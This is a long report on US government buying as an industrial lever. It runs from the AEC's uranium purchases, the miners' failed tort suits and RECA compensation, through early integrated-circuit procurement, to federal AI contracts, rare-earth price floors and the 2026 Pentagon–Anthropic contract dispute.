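Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. Congress gave partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people claim damages for negligence by federal officials much as they could from a private person. But the Act excludes claims over an official's "discretionary function", even if the official abused that discretion. In 1953 the Supreme Court applied the exclusion to a suit over government fertiliser that exploded aboard ships at Texas City. The Court held that the exclusion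 covered the acts of both the officials who planned the fertiliser programme and the subordinates who carried out the plan.

If an inspector forgets a monthly mine test that his agency's rules require, a court may award damages because the rules left him no choice. If the agency decides not to inspect mines at all because it thinks the states should do it, a court cannot award damages, however bad the decision.

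In July 1984 Copple dismissed the eleven claims on this ground. He held that senior officials had deliberately left mine safety to the states, and that the Surgeon General had made a policy decision not to warn the miners. His court therefore had no power to hear the case.

Copple agreed with much of the miners' account of the facts. He had "no doubt" that radiation in the mines had caused their high rate of lung cancer. He found that radon's decay products had caused all the lung and respiratory cancers in the sample, though one man's bladder cancer had another cause. He also found that mine operators had successfully resisted better ventilation, although the PHS had shown that it was fairly cheap. Federal officials and members of Congress had known about the radiation levels since the first survey. But Copple agreed with the government that the PHS doctors had followed the ethical standards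 of their day.

He had to distinguish a recent case from Utah, in which another judge had awarded damages to people exposed to fallout from bomb tests. Officials there had ordered field staff to warn residents, and the staff had reassured them instead. In the uranium mines the policy was to say nothing, and the staff had followed it. Under this reasoning the government was safer if it decided to warn nobody than if it decided to warn people and did it badly. (An appeals court reversed the Utah judgment in 1987.)

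ACHRE, the federal committee that later reviewed the miners' treatment, criticised the ruling. Copple had written that the government needed an uninterrupted flow of uranium, but he had not explained how a radon limit would have interrupted it. Better air might even have made it easier to hire miners. He had also not considered the AEC's limits for beryllium plants. And he had accepted that the results of a group study cannot be applied to its individual members, but ACHRE pointed out that a doctor can tell a man the odds for people with his exposure. These criticisms weaken Copple's account of the history more than his legal conclusion, because the law protects even bad policy decisions.

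The miners appealed and lost again in August 1985. They argued that the exclusion should cover only decisions about regulation. Judge J. Blaine Anderson, writing for the appeals court, rejected this and quoted a passage from the law's legislative history that extends the protection to "the expenditure of Federal funds". On that reading, the AEC's choice of terms for its mill contracts would very likely have been protected too. Anderson mentioned the safety terms in the AEC's own mine leases, but he did not discuss whether the agency could have set similar terms through its purchases.

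The miners then asked the Supreme Court to review the case, but it declined. According to the government's *Memorandum for the United States in Opposition*, the miners argued that the government's special duty of trust towards American Indians should override the exclusion.

Companies that had sued the government over prices did better. Industrial Uranium won payment for its vanadium because an AEC circular had promised it. The AEC's circulars did not promise miners clean air. Under American law, then, a government that buys an industry's output can be held to the terms it offers, but it faces little legal risk for leaving out safety terms.

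### Compensation from Congress

Copple wrote that the miners' tragedy "cries for redress", and that Congress would have to provide it. An AEC advisory committee had worked on a draft compensation law in the early 1960s, and Labor Secretary Wirtz had proposed one in 1967. Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA) in October 1990, and in it apologised on behalf of the nation to the miners, to people exposed to fallout, and to their families. The Justice Department started processing claims in April 1992, according to *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*, by Congress's audit agency, GAO.

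A miner with lung cancer or certain other lung diseases could receive $100,000, and his family could claim if he had died. For lung cancer, he had to show exposure of at least 200 to 500 working level months (WLM), with higher thresholds for smokers and older men. A miner reached 200 WLM in 20 months in air at 10 working levels, or in almost 17 years at 1 working level.

ACHRE thought 200 WLM was a reasonable threshold for miners as a group, because at about that exposure radon was more likely than not to have caused a given cancer. But many individual miners whose cancers probably came from radon would fall below it. People who had lived downwind of the bomb tests had to meet a much lower standard. The committee also found little scientific support for treating smokers differently, since radon seemed to multiply the risk by about the same amount for smokers and nonsmokers.

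Proving exposure was harder still, because a claimant needed records of which mines he had worked in, for how long, and the radiation readings there. Many men had moved from one small mine to another, and readings for some mines were scarce. The PHS stopped surveying the reservation's mines after 1952 and left the job to the Bureau of Mines and Arizona. A widow also needed a marriage certificate. ACHRE noted that such records were often missing, particularly for Navajo families, and proposed that time worked underground should be enough.

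In July 2000 Congress lowered the threshold to 40 WLM for smokers and non-smokers alike and made mill workers and ore haulers eligible. It later let miners qualify by a year's work instead, much as ACHRE had proposed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026), the Justice Department must take Native American law and custom into account as far as it can when handling claims, and lawyers may charge at most 2 percent of the award on a first claim. Uranium workers who qualify also receive $50,000 and free treatment for the illness under a separate programme for nuclear workers.

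### The lapse in 2024 and the renewal in 2025

RECA closed to new claims on June 10, 2024. Congress revived it on July 4, 2025, in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law. Claimants now have until December 31, 2027 to file, and they have another year to supply medical documents, according to one clinic's guide, *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*.

The payment for uranium workers is still $100,000, as it was in 1990. It would be nearly $250,000 if it had kept up with consumer prices. But more people can now claim the payment. The old rules covered work up to the end of 1971, and the new ones cover work from 1942 to 1990, in eleven states. Congress also added core drillers, who took rock samples for mining companies, and people who cleaned up old mines and mills.

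Many workers in the later years produced uranium only for power companies, not the AEC, so the public now compensates some of them for illnesses from work done for private customers.

By August 24, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department had dealt with claims since the programme began as follows:

| Group | Approved | Denied | Pending | Awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
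| Uranium workers | 9,812 | 5,165 | 1,203 | $980 million |
| People downwind of bomb tests | 31,175 | 5,329 | 21,891 | $1,753 million |
| Participants in bomb tests | 5,837 | 4,027 | 112 | $429 million |
| Residents near Manhattan Project waste | 5,170 | 1 | 17,946 | $235 million |
| **Total** | **51,994** | **14,522** | **41,152** | **$3,397 million** |

The department had rejected about a third of the uranium workers' claims it had decided. Before the renewal, it had rejected about a sixth of the downwind claims. Uranium workers had to give stricter proof of exposure, which may explain part of the gap, though they also had to document different diseases.

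The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Surpasses $1B In Awards Under Reauthorized Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2026) reports that the renewed programme received more than 67,000 claims and approved 14,000, worth over $1 billion, between July 2025 and November 17, 2026. A month earlier, WBAP's *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M* (2026) reported $859 million in approvals and a backlog of nearly 50,000 claims. If the department takes more than twelve months to decide a complete application, the claimant wins automatically.

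Very little of this money has gone to uranium workers. The Department of Justice's *Awards to Date 04/20/2026* (2026) shows 790 claims from them under the new law, 3 percent of the total. The department had approved 123, for $12.3 million, and denied one. Cold War Patriots (2026), a group that campaigns for nuclear workers, had expected thousands of claims and pointed to a lack of public awareness. Claims were probably also low because many miners from the 1950s, or their families, had already received their one payment. The newly eligible men mostly worked after the stricter radon limit took effect in 1971, so fewer of them should have become ill.

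Relatives exposed at home have no compensation category. *What The Mines Left Behind* (Wild, 2026) describes a father in Sawmill, Arizona, whose children ran to hug him after work while his jeans and jacket were covered in yellow dust. Those children could claim compensation if they met the rules for people downwind of the bomb tests, but not for their exposure to the dust.

### Mill waste and abandoned mines

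Nearly all the ore that went into a mill came out as tailings, a sandy waste that still held most of the ore's radium and so kept giving off radon. At the Mexican Hat mill's yield of 5.21 pounds of oxide per ton of ore, producing the 349 million pounds that the AEC bought would have left about 67 million tons of tailings.

Builders in Grand Junction, Colorado, had used tailings in construction. Albrethsen and McGinley report that Congress set up a federal and state programme in 1972 to deal with the affected buildings. In 1978 Congress passed a broader law, the Uranium Mill Tailings Radiation Control Act, to clean up sites where processing had stopped. By 1982 the government had designated about 24 of these sites, including mills, smaller ore-treatment plants, and places where companies had burned uranium-bearing lignite.

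The federal government paid 90 percent of the cost at most of these sites and the states paid the rest. The surface cleanup had cost about $1.5 billion by the end of the 1990s. At mills that went on to sell to power companies, waste from government and private orders lay in the same piles. Congress agreed in 1992 to reimburse the owners of these mills for the government's share of the cleanup. The Department of Energy still had $5.115 million for these claims and similar ones from thorium plants in fiscal 2026.

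The 1978 law covered mills but not most of the mines. In the early 2020s, the Environmental Protection Agency counted 523 abandoned uranium mines on and around Navajo land. Legal settlements with mining companies and the federal government had provided about $1.7 billion to assess and clean up 230 of them, or roughly $7.4 million each. At that rate, the other 293 would need another $2.2 billion, though the mines without funding may not resemble the rest.

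### The later bills beside the price of the uranium

The AEC paid $2.98 billion for domestic concentrate, or roughly $32 billion in 2025 money, because consumer prices rose about elevenfold between 1960, near the middle of the programme, and 2025. The later costs are harder to convert because the payments were spread over decades. In the table, the lower figure for RECA assumes that the government paid everything recently, and the higher figure assumes that it paid everything in 1992.

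| | Dollars at the time | 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium concentrate | $2.98 billion | about $32 billion |
| RECA awards to uranium workers | $0.98 billion | $1.0 to $2.3 billion |
| Surface cleanup of inactive mill sites | about $1.5 billion | $3 to $4 billion |
| Funds for 230 mines on or near Navajo land | about $1.7 billion | about $2.3 billion |

The three later costs add up to between a fifth and a little over a quarter of what the uranium cost. Compensation for workers is the smallest, at 3 to 7 percent. That equals 26 to 60 cents a pound on the AEC's average purchase price of $8.52, more than the 20 cents the agency cut from the Mexican Hat price in 1958.

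The comparison understates the harm. It omits the nuclear workers' programme, whose payments of $50,000 each could have added up to $490 million, plus medical bills. It also omits polluted groundwater and the 293 mines without funding. A fixed payment does not measure what a family lost, and the Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2014) calls the awards "partial restitution". The total also excludes miners who died before 1990 without relatives who could claim, and those who could not find their records.

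Other omissions have the opposite effect. Some of the compensation and cleanup relates to uranium that power companies bought. The $32 billion uranium bill also leaves out what the government spent on the programme's roads, drilling and geological surveys.

The AEC's budget covered almost none of these later costs. Taxpayers paid for the compensation and most of the mill cleanup, while mining companies or their successors paid part of the cost of cleaning up the mines. If the AEC had been required to set aside 50 cents a pound for sick miners from the start, its officials would have had a financial reason to ask whether ventilation fans were cheaper.

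## How large a buyer of chips and computing the state has been, 1962 to 2026

In 1962, while the AEC was buying more uranium than it wanted, federal agencies were also the only customers for integrated circuits, a new kind of chip that combined several transistors and their connections on one piece of silicon. American firms sold $4 million worth that year, all of it for government equipment, mainly missiles and the Apollo moon programme. This was the most the chip market has ever resembled the uranium market of the 1950s, but the government did not remain the only buyer for long.

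### The integrated circuit

The economist John Tilton calculated the government's share in a 1971 study that later histories rely on. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND paper on the chip industry, reproduces his figures. The average prices below come from the Electronic Industries Association, a trade body.

| Year | Total sales | Sales to government | Government share | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
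| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% | about $31 |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% | $18.50 |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% | $8.33 |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% | $5.05 |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% | $3.32 |
| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% | $2.33 |

The government figures for 1962 to 1964 are Tilton's estimates. Mowery (2011), in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, gives another series, in which the share was only 55 percent in 1965 on the same total of $79 million, so the two series must count government purchases differently. The share falls in both series, and in Mowery's it was 36 percent in 1969, 20 percent in 1974 and 10 percent in 1978.

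The government's share of the chip market shrank even though its purchases grew almost thirtyfold between 1962 and 1968. Other buyers' purchases grew faster because the price had fallen by 95 percent in six years. A 20 percent share of the 1974 market was still worth about $240 million.

Government orders did much to bring the price down. Tilton found that the cost of making these early devices fell by 20 to 30 percent each time the industry's cumulative output doubled. Dividing sales by price gives about 80,000 integrated circuits in 1962 and about 244 million from 1962 to 1968, so cumulative output doubled between eleven and twelve times. The price fell from $50 to $2.33 over the same period, or 23 percent per doubling, which is within Tilton's range. The government paid for most of the early, expensive output, spending $54 million of the $61 million that all customers spent on integrated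 circuits from 1962 to 1964.

A large buyer of chips makes them cheaper, which attracts other buyers, whereas buying more uranium raised its price. The government's dominance of the chip market was therefore likely to be temporary unless it used the law to keep other customers away, which it did not try to do.

In 1962, NASA chose integrated circuits for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft, and the Air Force chose them for its Minuteman II missile. These two decisions moved the circuits into large-scale production. Private customers were more cautious. IBM, then the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm, decided against integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers.

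Apollo's role as a buyer of integrated circuits is easy to exaggerate. The Computer History Museum's *1962* calls Apollo's guidance computer the largest user of the circuits through 1965, with 200,000 units at $20 to $30 each. That is $4 million to $6 million, about a twentieth of the $111 million the government spent on integrated circuits from 1962 through 1965. Apollo can have been a dominant customer only at the very beginning, and the museum says Minuteman took the lead in 1965.

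### What the purchases gave the government

Uranium oxide is much the same whoever makes it, so the AEC had little reason to influence its design. Government spending on chips, by contrast, had its greatest effect on design. The military needed parts that were light, used little power and survived heat and radiation. Germanium, the usual material for early transistors, could not withstand the heat, and military demand was a major reason manufacturers switched to silicon.

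The government also influenced which firms could enter the business. Western European defence ministries mostly bought from established suppliers, but the American services gave large orders to firms with little or no record of military work, such as Texas Instruments. New firms received only 22 percent of federal semiconductor research contracts in 1959, yet they made 63 percent of the industry's sales. Mowery concludes that purchasing did at least as much as research funding to shape the industry. The history of the integrated circuit supports this conclusion. Jack Kilby built the first one at Texas Instruments without government research money, while the Army, Navy and Air Force were each funding a different approach to miniaturisation, none of which prevailed.

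The military required a "second source", another American company able to make an identical part, in case the first supplier failed. The first supplier had to share its design and enough know-how for the copy to match. This spread manufacturing knowledge through the industry, which the AEC's mill contracts were not designed to do.

In the middle and late 1950s the government paid roughly twice as much per semiconductor device as private customers did, partly because it wanted better devices. It also made progress payments, which gave firms cash before they delivered. Like the AEC after March 1951, it paid generously instead of using its position to get low prices, because it wanted to create a new industry.

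But the government's hold over the companies was much weaker than the AEC's hold over a uranium mill. In 1962 integrated circuits made up less than 1 percent of American semiconductor sales, and the government bought 39 percent of all semiconductors. Its share of all semiconductor sales never exceeded 48 percent. Unlike a mill at Mexican Hat, which had only uranium to sell, a company that disliked the military's terms for integrated circuits could go on selling transistors to makers of radios and computers.

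Buying chips also did not give the government a say over who else received them, though secrecy law might have. Slomovic reports that Bell Laboratories, which invented the transistor in 1947, feared the military would classify the invention, so it gave the services only a week's notice before announcing it publicly. The military let the announcement go ahead.

Even a buyer that is far from dominant can matter if it commits at the right moment. When IBM was deciding in the early 1950s whether to produce its model 650 computer, it forecast sales of 250 machines, 50 of them to the federal government. Mowery reports that the prospect of those 50 sales influenced IBM's decision to produce the computer, of which it eventually sold 1,800.

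### How the influence faded

By 1973 the government was buying only 6 percent of American semiconductors. Commercial manufacturers had become reluctant to make military chips because orders were hard to predict and the chips had to pass special reliability tests. Manufacturers also had to keep making the chips for as long as a weapon was in service, often long after civilian customers had stopped buying them. By the 1970s, military parts often performed worse than commercial ones, although they tolerated more heat and vibration.

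The Defense Department launched the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit programme around 1980 to try to regain the lead. It planned to spend a little over $200 million in six years but spent nearly $900 million in ten. According to Mowery, the programme failed to meet its objectives and showed how little influence the government had left. Slomovic, writing while the programme was still running, was less critical, and reported that the first chips had met their technical goals but that only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving them. The contractors blamed weapons managers who did not want to risk untried parts.

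The department wanted the new technology to spread among defence contractors but stay out of commercial products, where Soviet engineers might copy it. But the contractors wanted to sell it commercially and keep it from their rivals. Intel refused to take part. IBM combined the new technology with its own proprietary methods, which the department could not force it to share.

From 1962 to 1964, the government helped to create an industry by buying $54 million of finished circuits. Allowing for inflation, it spent about five times as much on the later programme, with much less effect, though the comparison is loose because the later money paid for development. The later programme achieved less because the government's share of the market had fallen, and a company for which it was only one customer in ten could refuse its requests.

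### What $91.8 billion in AI contracts means

The most-quoted measure of current federal AI buying comes from Denford, Dawson and Desouza's Brookings study, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026). They found 1,743 federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. These contracts had $7.2 billion obligated and a potential value of $91.8 billion, of which the Defense Department accounted for $90.7 billion, or about 99 percent.

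Obligated money is money the government has legally committed. Potential value is what it would spend if it took up every option and placed every order the contracts allow. Most of the potential value is in contracts under which an agency places orders over time and agrees a price for each. The agency can stop far below the limit, so the $91.8 billion is a ceiling, and the government has so far committed less than 8% of it. Unlike the annual maximum in a mill contract, which limited how much the AEC had to buy, a modern ceiling limits how much an agency may choose to buy.

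The growth figures need care, because the same three researchers have published them in three places and the numbers do not all agree:

- **Obligations.** The Brookings study reports a rise of 966 percent, from $675 million to $7.2 billion, and the arithmetic is right. Their follow-up, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*, keeps the percentage but gives the starting figure as $355 million, which was the potential value in their 2022 report. Dawson, Denford and Desouza, in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, an article for IBM, go back to $675 million.
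- **Defence.** The study says that the Defense Department's potential value rose 1,605 percent, from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion. Those two amounts give a rise of about 2,000 percent. For 1,605 percent to be right, the starting figure would have to be $5.3 billion, more than the $4.6 billion for the whole government.
- **Time.** The latest contracts cover about two and a half years, from September 2023 to March 2026, and the previous batch covers about 20 months. Obligations per year therefore rose from roughly $400 million to $2.9 billion, or about sevenfold. That is still very fast, but it is not the nearly elevenfold increase that the headline percentage implies.

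Little of this money seems to go to chips. According to the study, two industry codes, one for professional and technical services and one for information, account for 98 percent of federal AI spending. That figure is less reliable than it looks, because the obligations listed under the two codes total only $383 million, about 5 percent of the $7.2 billion. They probably belong to the previous batch, and many recent contracts have no code yet. The list of leading vendors is better evidence. Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC sell software, research, advice and staff. When one of them needs computing for a federal project, it usually rents it from a cloud company, which chooses the chips. The government is then two steps away from the chipmaker, and it has no equivalent of the AEC's published prices, which reached independent miners even though the AEC was one step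 away from them.

The count could also be too low. A search for "AI" misses server or cloud storage contracts that do not use the term, and secret programmes do not appear in public contract records.

### Federal spending beside private investment

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is about $740 billion. Federal AI contracts compare with it as follows:

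| Federal measure | Amount | As a share of $740 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations, average per year | $2.9 billion | 0.4% |
| All obligations, September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | 1.0% |
| Potential value, if spread over five years | $18.4 billion a year | 2.5% |
| Potential value, if all spent in one year | $91.8 billion | 12.4% |

The top row is the fairest comparison because both figures cover a single year. The third row assumes a five-year spread, and the last row describes something nobody expects.

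The federal and company figures cover different kinds of spending, so the percentages are not true market shares. The federal figures are mostly payments for services, while the companies' figures cover buildings, power equipment and chips around the world, and in Amazon's case warehouses as well. Some federal money also reaches the same four companies as cloud revenue and helps pay for their investment. The $740 billion leaves out Oracle, the AI laboratories' own projects and everything in China, which makes the government's share look larger than it is. None of this is big enough to change the conclusion, since the federal figure would come to only 4 percent even if it were ten times higher.

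The federal share is smaller when measured against all AI spending worldwide. Denford and colleagues cite a forecast of $2.5 trillion for that spending in 2026, about 54 percent of it on infrastructure. Federal obligations of $2.9 billion a year are about a tenth of 1 percent of the $2.5 trillion.

In 1978 the American government still bought 10 percent of integrated circuits, though it had already lost most of its influence over them. To match 10 percent of the four companies' investment, it would have to spend $74 billion a year on AI computing, about 25 times what it now obligates for all AI.

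### American projects and who pays for them

The largest civilian effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. The Department of Energy, which inherited most of the AEC's laboratories, runs it. The department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes it as a national effort to build the world's most powerful scientific platform. The department had selected 297 projects by October 2026, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

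Suppliers provide much of the computing for free. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports $2.4 billion in contributions from Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. That is nearly as much as all federal agencies together obligate for AI in a year, but companies tend to value credits at list price, which is much more than an hour on an idle machine costs them. Host (2026) explains in *Genesis Mission's Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* that the companies hope their contributions will lead to future revenue.

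The AEC, by contrast, financed its suppliers, for example by lending Texas-Zinc money before the company's mill had opened. A government that accepts free computing saves money but gives up a buyer's main bargaining power, which is the ability to withhold payment. A company that dislikes how the department uses its credits can decline to renew them.

Genesis also has public money, which Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, puts at $5 billion. Even if the department spent all of it on computing within a year, that would equal 0.7 percent of the four companies' investment. Some of the money may not be new. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, covers reports that the office of Darío Gil, the mission's leader, was diverting research funds to Genesis. Gil disputed the reports.

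A plan by Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, would give the government a much larger machine. In July 2026 the laboratory asked companies and universities to comment on a national centre with 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that private investors would provide most of the money and that Nvidia, which makes the chips, had signed on as an "anchor partner". In the uranium industry the anchor was the customer, whose promise to buy let a company finance its mill.

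Assuming each GPU cost $50,000, including its share of servers, cooling and building, the centre would cost about $5 billion. The Energy Department, Nvidia and Oracle had already announced Solstice, a 100,000-GPU machine for Argonne, in October 2025. The two plans may overlap, so adding them together could count some GPUs twice.

Amazon has gone furthest in building ahead of government demand, a risk no uranium company would have taken with a mill. In November 2025 its cloud business, AWS, announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in data centres for American government customers, some of them for secret and top-secret work. The full $50 billion would equal about 17 years of federal AI obligations at $2.9 billion a year. Amazon must expect government demand to grow greatly, or to come largely from contracts that do not mention AI.

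Once the data centres are built, though, the government may have more leverage over Amazon than its small share of the market suggests. A building designed for secret work would attract few other tenants, so Amazon, like the owner of a finished uranium mill, would probably keep it running even if the price did not cover the cost of construction. The chips give the government less leverage, because Amazon could move them to a commercial data centre.

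### Purchases abroad

Other governments have chosen quite different arrangements. The table gives the sizes that the companies and governments announced, except that the entry for China is based on a Reuters report from November 2025.

| Project | Size | Who owns the machines | Who decides their use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission credits | $2.4 billion, including AI tools | The companies that contribute them | The Energy Department and its partners, within what the companies offer |
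| Argonne centre (proposed) | 100,000 GPUs | Not settled; mostly private money | Not settled |
| AWS government data centres | Up to $50 billion, about 1.3 gigawatts | Amazon | The agencies that rent them |
| British purchase commitment | Up to £100 million | The buyer, once suitable chips exist | The buyer |
| EU AI gigafactories (planned) | Up to five sites, about 100,000 chips each | Public-private consortia | The consortia, with some time for public users |
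| India's shared pool | More than 38,000 GPUs | Private cloud companies | Officials approve users for subsidised time |
| Chinese state-funded data centres | Over $100 billion in state funding since 2021 | State bodies and companies with state backing | The owners, under state rules on which chips to buy |

Britain's scheme is the nearest in form to what the AEC did in 1948. The government has promised to be the first customer for British AI chips that meet an agreed standard, before anyone has made them. The £100 million it has promised, about $130 million, is small compared with the $54 million that American agencies spent on integrated circuits from 1962 to 1964, which would be worth about $560 million today. A new company might still find the promise useful in raising money, as IBM found the prospect of 50 government orders useful, but it could not survive on those sales for long.

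The European Union is paying for computing to be built in Europe, but most of the chips will probably come from American designers. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for five AI gigafactories in February 2025 and expects private investors to cover most of the cost. If all five are built at full size, they will hold about 500,000 chips. That would be a large order, but several consortia would place it over several years, each bargaining with Nvidia separately.

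India subsidizes the use of GPUs instead of buying them. The government chooses cloud companies that have GPUs or are willing to get them, and pays up to 40 percent of the cost for approved researchers, start-ups and public bodies. These users were paying about 65 rupees (75 cents) an hour in 2025. The subsidy gives officials a say in who gets cheap computing, but hardly any control over what the companies do with the rest of their machines.

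China comes closest to spending public money as the AEC did, to build up a domestic industry. Reuters reported that the authorities had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and had ordered those less than 30 percent complete to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. This gave Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese designers customers who could not buy from Nvidia, even where Nvidia's chips were better. But private companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also buy AI chips in very large numbers, so the state is not the Chinese chipmakers' only customer.

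## Price floors, contract terms and compulsion, 2022 to 2026

The US government is again supporting prices by buying, though it is buying raw materials and not AI chips. In December 2022 the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency bought uranium from American producers for a new national reserve. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed a ten-year agreement with MP Materials, which runs the country's only large rare-earth mine, at Mountain Pass, California.

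### The uranium reserve

Five companies sold the reserve about 1.1 million pounds of uranium oxide. Four of them announced their prices, which ranged from $59.50 to $70.50 a pound and averaged about $62, roughly 30 percent above the market price of around $48 at the time. The AEC bought about as much domestic uranium every eleven or twelve days in fiscal 1961.

The companies delivered oxide they had already produced, and the government made no commitments about later output. American producers made only about 194,000 pounds in 2022, so the sale was welcome income, but it gave no one a reason to open a new mine. In 2020 the first Trump administration had proposed a programme closer to the AEC's, at $150 million a year for ten years, but Congress provided only a single payment of $75 million.

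Power companies bought about 40 million pounds of uranium that year, most of it foreign, so a producer deciding whether to reopen a mine had to consider these buyers first.

### A price floor for rare earths

The Defense Department guaranteed MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for its main product, an oxide of neodymium and praseodymium. That was nearly twice the Chinese market price at the time. The two metals go into the strong magnets in electric motors and guided missiles.

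The department can keep this promise without buying the oxide. If the market price is $60 a kilogram, MP Materials collects $60 from its customer and $50 from the government. At 6,000 tonnes a year, roughly what the company hopes to produce, that would cost the government $300 million a year. Once a new magnet factory is running, the department will receive 30 percent of any amount above $110, so at a price of $140 it would get $9 a kilogram. It also promised to ensure that military or commercial customers buy all of that factory's magnets for ten years.

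| | AEC | Uranium reserve, 2022 | MP Materials, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Published minimum for ore, negotiated price for concentrate | $59.50 to $70.50 a pound where announced | At least $110 a kilogram |
| Duration | Ore prices to March 1962; mill contracts usually five years or more | A single purchase | Ten years |
| Share of output | All of a mill's concentrate up to a yearly maximum, until 1958 | About 1.1 million pounds from stock | No duty to buy oxide; buyers assured for all the new factory's magnets |
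| Who could benefit | Any miner with eligible ore; mills that won a contract | Five companies | One company |
| Government shareholding | None | None | About 15 percent, if it converts its preferred shares and uses its warrants |

The AEC took possession of the uranium it bought, so it could decide where the uranium went. The Defense Department guarantees MP Materials a price for its oxide as generous as any the AEC offered, but has given up most of the control over where the oxide goes. Within a week of the agreement, MP Materials announced a $500 million deal to supply magnets to Apple.

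MP Materials also faced a different risk from the uranium mills, which had to worry that the AEC would cut its price after they had spent their money. Chinese producers could sell below MP's costs for long enough to ruin it. A floor that tops up the market price protects against that without closing the market to anyone.

The shareholding addresses a problem the AEC never solved, the windfall its prices gave the owners of good deposits. The Defense Department paid $400 million for preferred shares that it can convert at about $30 each, and the company's stock rose by half on the day of the announcement. The public therefore has a claim on part of the windfall that its guarantee created. But the department now has a financial interest in one producer and may someday have to decide whether to help a rival.

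### Contract terms for AI

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government, agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic that each would offer its models to federal agencies for $1 for a year. At that price, the government has almost no money to withhold. The companies presumably wanted federal workers to get used to their products, and hoped to charge full price later.

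The government has used the contracts to set rules instead, as the Labor Department did for uranium mines in 1967. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write contracts that bar suppliers from training their models on non-public government data without consent. That July, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and free of ideological bias, and to charge suppliers that break this rule for removing their models.

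In March 2026 the GSA proposed a much broader clause that would require companies to license their AI for "any lawful" government purpose and to supply only American systems. The first requirement was already central to a dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department discussed putting Claude on its internal platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses".

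Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

The dispute became public in early 2026. The later court dates below come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

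| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 9 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" term in all the department's AI contracts |
| February 24 | He gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept |
| February 26 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refuses |
| February 27 | Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products; Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with the company |
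| March 3 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| March 9 | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C. |
| March 26 | Lin temporarily blocks the February orders and one designation |
| April 8 | The appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a second designation, under another law |
| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 25 | The appeals court upholds the second designation, two to one |
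| October 13 | Anthropic asks for a rehearing by the full appeals court |

At the meeting on February 24, Hegseth threatened to exclude Anthropic from government work as a security risk. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without restrictions.

Negotiations continued after he had chosen exclusion. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

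### What each side wanted

Hegseth argued for the department that elected leaders and the law should set the limits on military force, and that a supplier that set its own limits would hold a veto over operations. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, as saying that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and "not a tech company".

Michael had more specific complaints. He said that in December Anthropic had told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. (Amodei had told the department, before the designation, that the company had no objection to that use.)

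According to DW, Sean Parnell, a spokesman for the department, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, the two restrictions on its use of Claude would have barely limited its work in practice, and the argument was mostly about principle and what the department might want later.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei stressed that Anthropic supported military uses of AI and had put its models on classified networks. He objected to autonomous weapons, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for them. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was written before AI could assemble so much information about people, so requiring surveillance to be "lawful" was a weaker safeguard than it sounded. Amodei offered to help the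 department switch to another supplier.

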